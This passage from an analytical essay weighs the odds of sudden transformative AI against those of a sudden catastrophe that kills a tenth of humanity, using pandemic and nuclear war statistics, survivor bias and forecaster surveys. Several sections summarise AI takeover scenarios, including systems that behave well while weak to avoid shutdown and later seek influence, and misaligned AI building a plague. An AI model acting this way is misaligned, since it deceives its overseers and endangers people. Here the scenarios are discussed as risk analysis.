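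Nobody knows whether another eruption the size of Toba's would kill a tenth of humanity. The danger would come from sulphur in the upper atmosphere dimming sunlight and ruining harvests for a few years. Tambora, the largest eruption in recent centuries, killed around 100,000 people in 1815, only about 0.01% of those then alive, and spoiled the next summer's crops in Europe and North America.

An impact or an eruption would count as sudden, since most of the hunger would come in the first year or two. But even if the true rate of giant eruptions is five times the recorded rate, and each one kills a tenth of humanity, the chance of one over 24 years is only about 0.25%.

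### From smaller disasters to larger ones

For pandemics the usual method is to extrapolate with a power law. Under a power law, every time the size of a disaster grows by a given factor, its frequency falls by another fixed factor. If *P*(*x*) is the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a share *x* of humanity, then

P(x) = P(x₀) × (x₀/x)^α,

where *x*₀ is a smaller size for which there are data. The exponent α sets how quickly large events become rare. A low α means a "fat tail", in which huge disasters are not much rarer than big ones.

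Suppose an event that kills 0.3% of people, about 25 million today, has a 2% chance of happening each year. An event that kills 10% is 33 times as large. If the exponent α is 0.5, the yearly chance falls by a factor of √33, to about 0.35%. If α is 1, it falls by the full factor of 33, to 0.06%. The choice between these two unremarkable exponents changes the estimate almost sixfold. The starting rate matters much less, since doubling it only doubles the estimate.

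Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail of their list, the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. They report a tail parameter of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. This parameter is the inverse of α, so α is about 0.62. Within one standard error, α ranges from 0.47 to 0.91, and the yearly chance in the example above falls from 0.39% to 0.08% as α rises.

An α below 1 implies that the average size of an epidemic is infinite, and in practice the average of past epidemics keeps climbing as bigger ones occur. The true average must be finite, because no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale near the size of the world population, fit the curve to the stretched data and then convert back. For epidemics above their threshold, they get an expected toll of 20.1 million deaths, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the record. They also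 tested their conclusion by changing every death toll at random by up to 20%, and separately by dropping up to seven epidemics at a time, and it held both times.

Neither test checks whether a power law is the right curve. In *Scientific comment on “Tail risk of contagious diseases”*, Corral (2020) fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A log-normal also allows enormous events, but its tail eventually thins out faster than any power law's, and its average is finite. It fitted the full list well, and artificial data drawn from it looked like the real epidemics on all the tests. A power law did as well only among the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

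Corral also found that the exponent α was 0.344 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths and rose as the cut-off rose, as it would under a log-normal distribution, so there may be no single correct α.

The table applies each of these fits to the same example, a 2% yearly chance of an event that kills 0.3% of people. It includes the exponent of 0.71 that *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) reports for a separate record.

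| Curve | How much rarer a 10% event is | Chance per year | Chance within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.344 (Corral, low cut-off) | 3.3 times | 0.60% | 13% |
| α = 0.5 (illustration) | 5.8 times | 0.35% | 8% |
| α = 0.62 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 8.8 times | 0.23% | 5% |
| α = 0.71 (Marani and colleagues) | 12 times | 0.17% | 4% |
| Log-normal (Corral) | 14 times | 0.15% | 3.5% |
| α = 1 (illustration) | 33 times | 0.06% | 1.4% |

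The log-normal gives an estimate close to the one from the exponent of 0.71, so the shape of the curve matters less at this threshold than it seems to. It matters more for extinction, which is further out in the tail. The choice of exponent still changes the answer by a factor of nearly ten, and every row depends on the pattern among smaller epidemics continuing into a range with almost no cases.

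### How often large pandemics start

The 2% in that example was an assumption. Marani and colleagues tried to measure the rate, using 476 epidemics since 1600. They analyzed how severe epidemics are separately from how often new ones start. To see what diseases do without modern medicine, they fitted severity only to data from before 1946, leaving out epidemics that vaccines or treatments ended.

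A study of epidemics over three and a half centuries measured severity by intensity, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 per thousand a year. The study found that one curve described the intensities across the whole period, while the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold. The chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza therefore changed over time. It was about once in 91 years around 1918, and is once in 400 years at the rate at which epidemics started between 2000 and 2019.

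Marani et al. give a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years, which looks too narrow. It accounts for variation of up to half in each recorded intensity, but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong. The journal also published a correction to the paper, *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

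Extending their curve gives a rough figure for the 10% threshold. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity in five years would have an intensity of at least 20 per thousand a year, which the extended curve puts at about once in 1,000 years, or a 2.4% chance over 24 years. If the deaths all came within two years, the intensity would be at least 50 per thousand a year, which the curve puts at about once in 1,900 years, or 1.3% over 24 years. Both figures are upper limits, because a very intense epidemic can end before it has killed a tenth of the population.

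Two changes since 1945 affect the risk in opposite ways. New diseases may be crossing from animals to people more often because of damage to natural habitats. Marani and colleagues estimate that if the rate tripled, an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 would return about every 127 years, raising the 1.3% chance to almost 4%. But countermeasures have improved. They cite modelling which suggests that, without lockdowns and other restrictions, COVID would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. COVID vaccines were ready within a year, whereas the fastest previous vaccine took several.

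The far end of the curve is hard to believe. In a conference abstract from April 2021, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity now happens at least once in 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine takes only a year. The published paper doesn't include that estimate, but its curve gives a similar rate of about once in 10,000 years. At that rate, our species would have had about thirty such pandemics in its roughly 300,000 years. The comparison isn't fair, because people lived in small, scattered groups for most of that time, but it is a reason to suspect that the curve bends downward somewhere beyond the data. If it starts to bend before 10%, the 1.3% is too high too.

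### Nuclear war

There have been no small nuclear wars to extrapolate from. Based on there having been no nuclear war since 1949, Laplace's rule gave a 24% chance of one in the next 24 years. The natural way to improve that estimate is to study the occasions when one nearly started.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best-known close call with nuclear war. Others were false alarms. In 1979 a training program put a simulated Soviet attack on American warning screens. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was an error. In 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile fired from a submarine, and the alert reached President Yeltsin.

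President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. One such crisis in 77 years, at those odds, gives a yearly chance of 0.4% to 0.65%, or 10% to 14% over the next 24 years. That is about half the chance Laplace's rule gives. But this estimate depends on one man's impression of one crisis, and it leaves out the false alarms.

Near misses are hard to interpret because each one shows both that something can trigger a war and that somebody or something stopped it. We can't tell from Petrov's decision not to report an attack whether Soviet officers were generally sceptical of their computers, in which case the danger was small, or whether a different officer on duty would have reported one.

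A fault tree works backward from a war through the steps that could lead to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm happens once every five years, one in ten comes when leaders are ready to believe it, and they launch in one in ten of those cases. The chance of accidental war is then 0.2% a year. If both one-in-ten chances are really one in thirty, it is 0.02%. Decades without such a war are consistent with both estimates, so the record can't show which is right. Deliberate escalation, as in 1962, needs a separate branch.

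Most conceivable nuclear wars would also fall short of a catastrophe. The United States and Russia together have about 490 million people, 6% of the world, so even a war that killed all of them would not reach the 10% threshold. To pass it, a war would have to spread well beyond those two countries or cause a famine elsewhere.

Smoke from burning cities could cause such a famine by blocking sunlight, as a large eruption can. The main uncertainty is how much smoke would rise high enough to stay up for years, which depends on which cities burned and how. World grain stocks last only a few months, so if harvests failed badly, most deaths would probably come within two years, soon enough to count as sudden.

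Forecasts from the 2022 tournament allow a rough estimate of *k*, the chance that a nuclear war becomes a sudden catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is about 0.05% a year. If the yearly chance of war is 0.4% to 0.65%, *k* is about 8% to 12%. The estimate is rough because the forecasters may have had quite a different chance of war in mind. They also answered while a treaty still limited American and Russian arsenals. That treaty was due to expire in February 2026, with no provision for another extension.

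If *k* is about a tenth, the chance of a sudden nuclear catastrophe over 24 years is 1% to 1.5%, close to the figure for natural pandemics. Christiano gives a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, which puts *s*, the matching share for AI, well above a tenth. The evidence on nuclear war therefore shifts the near-tie under Laplace's rule towards AI, unless nuclear war is much more likely to cause famine than these forecasts suggest.

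### Does survival hide the danger?

All of these rates come from a past that humans survived. No one could find a past event that prevented humans from existing, even if such events were common on planets like Earth. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow, and because of it, the historical record might understate the danger.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes the bias with a simple model. Suppose each of 1,000 planets has a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it or still evolving afterwards. Observers appear on the 500 planets that avoid the catastrophe and on 50 of the 500 that it strikes. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers have the catastrophe in their past, so observers who went by their own history would guess a probability of 9%, when the true figure is 50%.

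The ratio of the true probability to the one that observers would infer is the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

In this example, η is 5.5. It can never exceed 1/*Q*, so the bias depends mainly on how likely humanity is to survive the event. For an event that kills a tenth of humanity, *Q* must be very close to 1. Even if one in ten such events eventually led to human extinction, η would be at most 1.11, and an estimate of 1% would rise to about 1.1% at most. If an event left no observers nine times in ten, the true risk could be almost ten times the apparent one. Survivor bias is therefore a serious concern for estimates of extinction risk but a minor one for estimates of catastrophe as defined here.

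Nuclear war may be an intermediate case. If a war in 1962 would have halved the number of people alive today, and we count people rather than planets, then by the same formula the peace since 1962 could understate the risk by up to a factor of two. Other uncertainties about nuclear war are larger, but a factor of two is enough to affect a close ranking.

There are ways to get around the bias. The Moon's craters record impacts that had no effect on human evolution. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the ages of planets. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on ones that formed early, before an accident had time to happen. Because the Earth formed relatively late, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that external events able to destroy it happen less than once in a billion years. That implies a chance below one in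 40 million over 24 years. This estimate doesn't cover wars or diseases, which people cause or spread.

A more radical objection is that there is no bias to correct. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas extends a model from Ćirković and colleagues and argues that they neglect a base rate. Thomas calls the anthropic shadow "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". Thomas also quotes the opposite view from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who wrote in 2019 that if humans could evolve only after ten million years without an asteroid impact, they would find such a gap in their past whatever the true rate of impacts.

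In the simple model, the chance that observers appear is 1 − P + PQ. If they do, the chance that they find no catastrophe in their past is (1 − P)/(1 − P + PQ). Multiplying the two gives 1 − P, the same probability someone would use if they ignored survivor bias. Once observers exist, a past without catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, but their existence is also evidence of safety, and together they give the ordinary estimate.

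The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. If they may, Thomas's argument seems right, because leaving out that evidence would mean ignoring half of the calculation. Someone who thinks that existence can't count, because nobody could have observed the alternative, will still want to correct for the anthropic shadow. At the 10% threshold the choice makes very little difference, because the correction is zero on the first view and at most about a tenth of the estimate on the second, except possibly for nuclear war.

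### Pathogens and weapons without a record

A more serious problem with the historical rates is that they leave out some of the most likely causes of a future catastrophe, because those causes are too new. Every epidemic that Marani and colleagues used to fit their curve began before scientists could edit a gene. Evolution favours pathogens that spread well, and killing most hosts quickly usually doesn't help a pathogen spread. Someone designing a pathogen as a weapon could aim for a combination of contagiousness and lethality that evolution doesn't favour, and could release it in several places at once, leaving less time to respond.

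Laboratory accidents are another possible source of pandemics. Some researchers make existing viruses more transmissible or more deadly to study them, and viruses have escaped from laboratories before. Whether COVID began with such an escape is still disputed. If it did, the historical rate of pandemics already includes both natural outbreaks and laboratory escapes, and only natural outbreaks have been happening since 1600.

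Genetic engineering dates from 1973, and no engineered pathogen is known to have caused a catastrophe since, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance had been 1% every year, several times higher than for any natural hazard in this section, there would still have been about a 59% chance of getting through those 53 years without a catastrophe. The chance was surely much lower in 1973 than it is now, because few people then had the skills, so the early years are even weaker evidence about the present risk.

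Protection may improve as well. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater and might spot an unknown pathogen before doctors see the first patients. Better ventilation would slow almost anything that spreads through the air. But these defences have to be in place beforehand, and the historical record can't show how well they would work against an attacker who had planned for them.

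War has already changed in this way once, with the invention of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, armies needed years and millions of soldiers to kill tens of millions of people. No one could have predicted from a statistical curve fitted to those wars that a few hundred missiles would eventually be able to kill as many in an afternoon.

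## How the two events overlap

Separate estimates of the two events leave out the links between them. AI could cause a catastrophe, a catastrophe could stop AI research, and both could happen in the same decade for unrelated reasons. Neither event implies the other, so the possible outcomes are both events, only transformative AI, only catastrophe, or neither. Which event is more likely depends on how the probability is divided among these four outcomes.

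### Four combinations

In the classic story of AI takeover, one AI system in a world otherwise much like today's improves within months until it is far better than people at everything, and then pursues goals its makers never intended. If it kills most people soon afterwards, the transformation and the catastrophe happen together.

Researchers usually sort stories of AI takeover by how abruptly AI's abilities grow, whether one system or many take over, and what went wrong with the systems' goals, not by how many people die. A takeover means only that AI systems with goals people would reject end up making the most important decisions. In a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent over a few months and divide the world's industries among themselves. In the first year, people get free housing and plenty of food. By the second year, they depend on machines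 they can no longer stop. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out. The transformation in this story is sudden, but the catastrophe is gradual if the deaths are spread over several decades.

Sudden transformative AI can also arrive without a catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call the best such outcome "cornucopia". In it, an AI with the goal of human flourishing runs a fully automated economy, which grows about as fast as computing hardware has historically improved, or 20–30% a year. That is about ten times the usual rate of world growth. It falls just short of the 30% threshold for explosive growth but would easily meet the broader definition of transformative AI. A takeover by an AI that kept everyone alive would also meet the broader definition, though few people would call it a good outcome.

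A sudden catastrophe without sudden AI could be a nuclear war or a pandemic in which AI plays no part, or it could come from AI that had improved gradually for years. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines many AI systems slowly taking over work such as policing, logistics and running companies. During training, some of them develop a drive to gain influence. While they are weak, they behave well to avoid being shut down. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack creates conditions unlike those in their training. A few systems fail, which worsens the shock and causes more to fail. Because the failures are correlated, a society that could cope with any one of them might not survive them all at once.

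Christiano's story may not belong with gradual AI, though. In the discussion below the essay, he said the gradual phase could look brief to an onlooker and that a robot takeover might follow after something like a year. If most of AI's effect on the world came in those last two years, the story would involve both sudden events. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman doubted that a halfway stage would last. He expected people with fairly well-behaved AI to use it to improve the rest, and people who could no longer correct their AI to lose nearly all control.

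Neither event happens if AI has only modest effects and no other disaster strikes. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a measure based on physical technology. Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in one calendar year.

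People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would quickly produce technologies that would have taken human scientists centuries. People who expect what is usually called a slow takeoff think AI would first have to automate its own physical supply chain, but that the world would still become unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff at all, and think AI would speed up research a little or merely stop it from slowing down.

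### When catastrophe is the likelier event

Let T be sudden transformative AI and C a sudden catastrophe from any cause, both within the same period. The chance of catastrophe is then

P(C) = P(C|T) × P(T) + P(C|not T) × (1 − P(T)).

P(C|T) is the chance of a catastrophe if sudden transformative AI happens, and P(C|not T) is the chance if it doesn't. Call them *a* and *b*. For illustration, let *a* be 15%, *b* 3% and P(T) 10%. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

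| | Sudden catastrophe | No sudden catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden transformative AI | 1.5% | 8.5% | 10% |
| No sudden transformative AI | 2.7% | 87.3% | 90% |
| Total | 4.2% | 95.8% | 100% |

With these inputs, sudden AI is more than twice as likely as sudden catastrophe. Catastrophe is the likelier event when

a × P(T) + b × (1 − P(T)) > P(T).

Collecting the terms in P(T) gives b > P(T) × (1 − a + b), so catastrophe is likelier when

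P(T) < b / (1 − a + b).

If *a* is 15% and *b* is 3%, the limit is 0.03/0.88, or 3.4%. The chance of catastrophe is then slightly higher than P(T) when P(T) is 3% (3.4% compared with 3%) and slightly lower when P(T) is 4% (3.5% compared with 4%).

None of these inputs is an estimate, so the table gives the limit for a range of values. Catastrophe is the more likely event if P(T) is below the limit.

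| Chance of catastrophe with sudden AI (*a*) | *b* = 1% | *b* = 3% | *b* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 15% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 23.1% | 50.0% |

The limit depends mainly on *b*. Raising *a* from 5% to 15% triples the danger from sudden AI but barely changes the limit, because a future with both events adds equally to the probability of each. Only futures with exactly one of the two events affect which event is more likely. In the example with P(T) at 10%, the probability of sudden AI without sudden catastrophe is 8.5%, and the probability of sudden catastrophe without sudden AI is 2.7%.

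If *a* equals *b*, sudden AI makes no difference to the chance of catastrophe, and the limit is *b*. If *a* is 100%, the limit is also 100%, so anyone who is certain that sudden transformative AI would quickly kill everyone must consider sudden catastrophe at least as likely as sudden AI.

A *b* of 3% is close to the sum of the rough 24-year figures for natural pandemics and nuclear war. It includes almost nothing for engineered pathogens or for AI that improves gradually, so the true value could be much higher. P(T) depends partly on the chance of AGI, which Davidson estimated from priors at about 11% by 2050. At that figure, sudden AI would be more likely than sudden catastrophe if AGI had more than about a 31% chance of transforming the world suddenly. Christiano's one-third chance of a fast takeoff is very close to that threshold. But Davidson's estimate excludes all evidence about what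 AI can now do. If that evidence raised the chance of AGI to 30%, the threshold would fall to about 11%.

### What belongs in each conditional probability

People in AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", which is easy to confuse with the value of *a*. Growiec and Prettner define p(doom|TAI) as the chance of human extinction after transformative AI arrives, and public guesses run from zero to nearly 100%. They define transformative AI as machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people, so their probability is conditional on what AI can do, regardless of how fast the world changes.

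*a* could be well above p(doom), because p(doom) counts only extinction. It could also be lower than p(doom), because extinction might come long after a takeover. Growiec and Prettner consider cases in which a hidden danger grows until a chance event sets it off, or in which the AI kills people only after it learns something new or gains a new ability. If that took fifty years, the deaths would fall outside a 24-year forecast.

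Their analysis covers takeovers but leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, both of which count toward *a*. A pandemic that has nothing to do with AI but happens in the same period also counts. P(C|T) is therefore not the chance that AI *causes* a catastrophe. It could be lower than *b* if sudden AI did more to help people prevent wars and diseases than to help start them.

The main reason to put *a* above *b* is that rapid change leaves little time to correct mistakes. Cotra argues that if a six-month lead in AI gave a country a lead of centuries in weapons, that country could probably impose its will on everyone else. Misaligned AI with a similar advantage might easily develop a plague that could wipe people out. In a gradual takeover, people would have to keep using dangerous systems through years of accidents and partial repairs, and the usual explanation is strong commercial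 or military competition. That makes gradual takeover less likely in one respect, but a less capable AI could take over if people had already put it in charge of factories and armies.

A catastrophe that only a sudden AI transformation could cause cannot be more likely than the transformation. Someone who gives such a catastrophe a 10% chance must give sudden transformative AI at least a 10% chance. If AI causes a catastrophe in 15% of sudden transformations, this kind of catastrophe is 15% as likely as a transformation. The limit doesn't apply to Christiano's cascade of failures, which doesn't need a sudden transformation, or to catastrophes that don't involve AI.

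### If catastrophe comes first

A catastrophe might delay AI for decades by destroying chip factories or killing the people who run them, but at the illustrative rates this hardly affects the comparison. If nothing interrupted it, sudden AI would have a 10% chance over 24 years, compared with 3% for catastrophe. If both have constant hazard rates and any catastrophe rules out sudden AI for the rest of the period, the chance of sudden AI falls to about 9.85%. The drop is small because a catastrophe prevents sudden AI only in the rare futures in which both events would have happened and the catastrophe came first.

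Smaller disasters could matter far more. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043. Their demanding standard included cheap, capable robots and AI that could do a person's work for less than $25 an hour. They gave the five technical steps probabilities of 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%, each assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplied together, these give about 1%.

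They then allowed for events that might derail progress. They gave war a 30% chance of doing so, a pandemic 10% and a severe depression 5%, for a 40% chance that at least one would. Adding regulation and delays caused by AI itself raised the total to 62%, which lowered the final estimate from about 1% to 0.4%. A 40% chance of derailment is compatible with a 3% chance of catastrophe because an event can derail AI without killing a tenth of humanity. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could set AI back by years while killing far less than 1% of the world's people.

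Critics objected to the way Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied these numbers. The war estimate relied heavily on Taiwan, but one of the technical steps was a huge expansion of chip production. If that expansion had happened, chips would probably come from many more places, and a war over Taiwan would do less damage. Similarly, strict regulation would probably have slowed the technical work, so it is less likely if all the technical steps have succeeded.

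The timing was also a problem. If the technical steps had only a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in most futures where they were, they would have been finished shortly before the deadline, leaving little time for a war to interrupt anything afterwards. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they meant events that would prevent transformative AGI from arriving by 2043 when it otherwise would have. They conceded that their figure for Taiwan might be too high.

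*The multiple stage fallacy* argues more generally that people tend to change their minds too little when they only imagine success at the earlier stages, even if they know that each probability should assume it. Its example is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. When Silver estimated Trump's chances in the later contests, he probably still pictured the weak candidate he had first taken Trump to be, rather than one who had already won the early contests.

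Another objection was that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for bad surprises but not for good ones. AI progress could speed up because of an international race, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI good enough at science to make the missing discoveries. One critic gave each of these a 5% chance of putting the world back on course for transformative AI, which raised the estimate from 0.4% to 14.2%. Even at 1% each, the estimate would be about 3.3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they hadn't given these cases explicit probabilities and that doing so led to much higher estimates.

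Christiano thought the main disagreement was about the automation of research and development. He expected it to shorten the time to AGI radically, which would make it one of the most important considerations in any forecast. If he is right, the technical steps are far from independent, because AI that can do research would help with all of them. The 0.4% is therefore poor evidence that sudden AI is the less likely event. The allowance for war and other disruptions is still useful, provided it doesn't count the same obstacle twice.

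The expectation of AI could also cause a disaster before AI arrives. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the approach of advanced AI. It could work like a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. For example, a government that believed a rival was months from decisive AI might attack the rival's data centres and start a nuclear war, even if the rival was decades away. Such a sudden catastrophe without sudden AI would raise *b*, and it would lower P(T) because it could also set back AI research.

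### Harm that builds up slowly

Many accounts of AI disaster centre on one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from many AI systems make one another worse. These harms gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Because the damage comes from this interaction, no single system has to be as powerful as the superintelligent system in the decisive view, which can reach almost everything.

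Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with an imagined world in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Because people no longer trust official information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

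Though the causes build up over many years, most of the deaths could come within two years of the blackout. The collapse would then be a sudden catastrophe, and would count towards *b* if there were no sudden AI transformation. If such collapses added two percentage points to the illustrative *b* of 3%, the limit on P(T) would rise from 3.4% to 5.6%. Anyone who estimates *b* from past wars and diseases alone would miss this risk.

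Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic also showed that governments and supply chains can survive a severe shock. Her scenario depends on both being much weaker by 2040, and she offers it as a thought experiment without giving it a probability.

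In other gradual scenarios, nothing sudden happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to run. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaced most workers, companies would have less reason to produce what people want, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

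People might notice this and still fail to stop it. They could try to protect jobs through politics, but companies that profited from AI could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Businesses and governments that kept people in charge would also risk losing out to rivals that didn't.

In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable or get richer but lose their influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, and they regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. But if the change took decades, it would fall in the same 87.3% in the table of four combinations as futures in which nothing goes wrong.

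Jedlička objects that both gradual accounts model only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. People who lose their jobs or political influence may strike, form parties, ban some uses of AI or revolt. Such resistance has often changed the course of a technology, so a smooth slide into powerlessness seems less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Resistance could stop the slide early, but it could also turn a slow loss of influence into a civil war or a war between states, and a large enough war would be a sudden catastrophe.

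## What forecasters say when asked about both

The probabilities in the last section's tables were only examples. Several studies have asked the same people about both advanced AI and catastrophe, so differences between the two forecasts don't come from differences between groups of forecasters. Most of the AI questions are about when the technology will arrive, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how suddenly it would then change the world.

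### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large study to ask forecasters about both. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them over four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments.

The Institute couldn't pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions that ran past 2030, it asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard about arguments they disagree with, but it also rewards simply knowing what one's colleagues think.

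The median superforecaster gave catastrophe from any cause a 9.05% chance by 2100. The figures for single causes were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1% for natural pathogens, 0.8% for engineered ones and 0.05% for hazards that people don't cause, such as asteroids. These add up to about 8%, which is close to the total even though the Institute asked about it separately, so the forecasts are reasonably consistent.

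Superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe by 2050 at 3.85%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.14% a year, or 3.3% over the 24 years used in earlier sections. Estimates based on the historical record were a little over 1% each for natural pandemics and nuclear war. The two approaches roughly agree, but they are not fully independent, because the nuclear estimate used the superforecasters' own 4% figure.

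The 30 AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly six times the superforecasters' estimate. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one from AI, while the experts thought an AI catastrophe about 1.5 times as likely as a nuclear one.

To find out when participants expected AGI, the Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five of them answered.

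These answers come close to ranking the two events. Superforecasters thought AGI was more than five times as likely as catastrophe by 2050, and about eight times as likely by 2100. *Sudden* transformative AI would be less likely than catastrophe by 2050 only if the chance that AGI leads to a sudden transformation were below about 19%. For 2100, the threshold is 12%. Both thresholds would be lower if the forecasts covered only catastrophes with most of their deaths within two years, since the tournament allowed five.

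After the tournament, the Institute asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that advanced AI had arrived by 2070. One version of the question assumed AGI, and the other assumed a year in which world output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%, half the growth rate used here for an economic explosion. The median superforecaster gave 1% in both cases, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without any condition. The experts gave 6% for AGI and 3% for very fast growth, compared with 2% without any condition.

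The Institute describes the superforecasters' change as more than a fourfold increase, but AGI might not have changed their estimate at all if the figures are taken literally. The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, and the median superforecaster had already put that at 1% in the tournament. The results don't suggest that participants saw explosive growth as more dangerous than AGI. With 23 experts in the follow-up, the gap between 6% and 3% may not mean much.

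### The expert panel in 2026

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It covers more of the field than the tournament did, because its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each early survey, while a tournament participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast.

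The most relevant results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed experts from 19 May to 10 June. It again defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The Institute asked experts to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

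If progress is slow, the median expert gives a catastrophe caused by AI a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%, and the median expert gives a catastrophe from any cause a 15% chance by 2100.

The Institute calculated what share of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median was about two thirds in the rapid future and 30% in the slow one. If the 2% risk from AI in the slow future is about 30% of the total, the total is 6% or 7%. Subtracting AI's part leaves about 5% for everything else in both futures. On these figures, faster AI adds its own danger but has little net effect on the likelihood of other disasters. This is a rough inference from medians, and some experts would reject it. In their written reasons, those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a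 disaster without AI is hard to imagine.

The panel's median forecasts also spread the risk over decades. In the rapid scenario, they imply a risk from AI of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year for the rest of the century. Half of the risk falls after 2050, at least two decades after AI has surpassed humans. A group that mainly feared a takeover within months of superhuman AI would put much more of the risk at the start. Some panellists may well fear this, since a median doesn't show minority views.

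Even in the rapid future, the panel's 10% for AI is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, probably because the Institute asked a different kind of expert. Its wording may also have mattered, since it asked the panel about catastrophes *directly* caused by AI. Growing optimism seems a poor explanation, because AI advanced quickly between the two forecasts.

Even the slow scenario may involve considerable AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), an online critique of an earlier version of these scenarios, argues that the slowest one already described AGI or something close to it. If panellists still pictured such capable systems in 2026, their 2% estimate is too high for a world in which AI stalls.

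The same critique quotes the Institute's question about the likelihood of each scenario, which asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The Institute at first presented this as a 23% probability, then corrected it after readers objected. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could also answer 23% for rapid progress, if they expected about that share of the panel to choose it. The figure therefore can't be used to weight the forecasts from the two futures when combining them into one overall probability.

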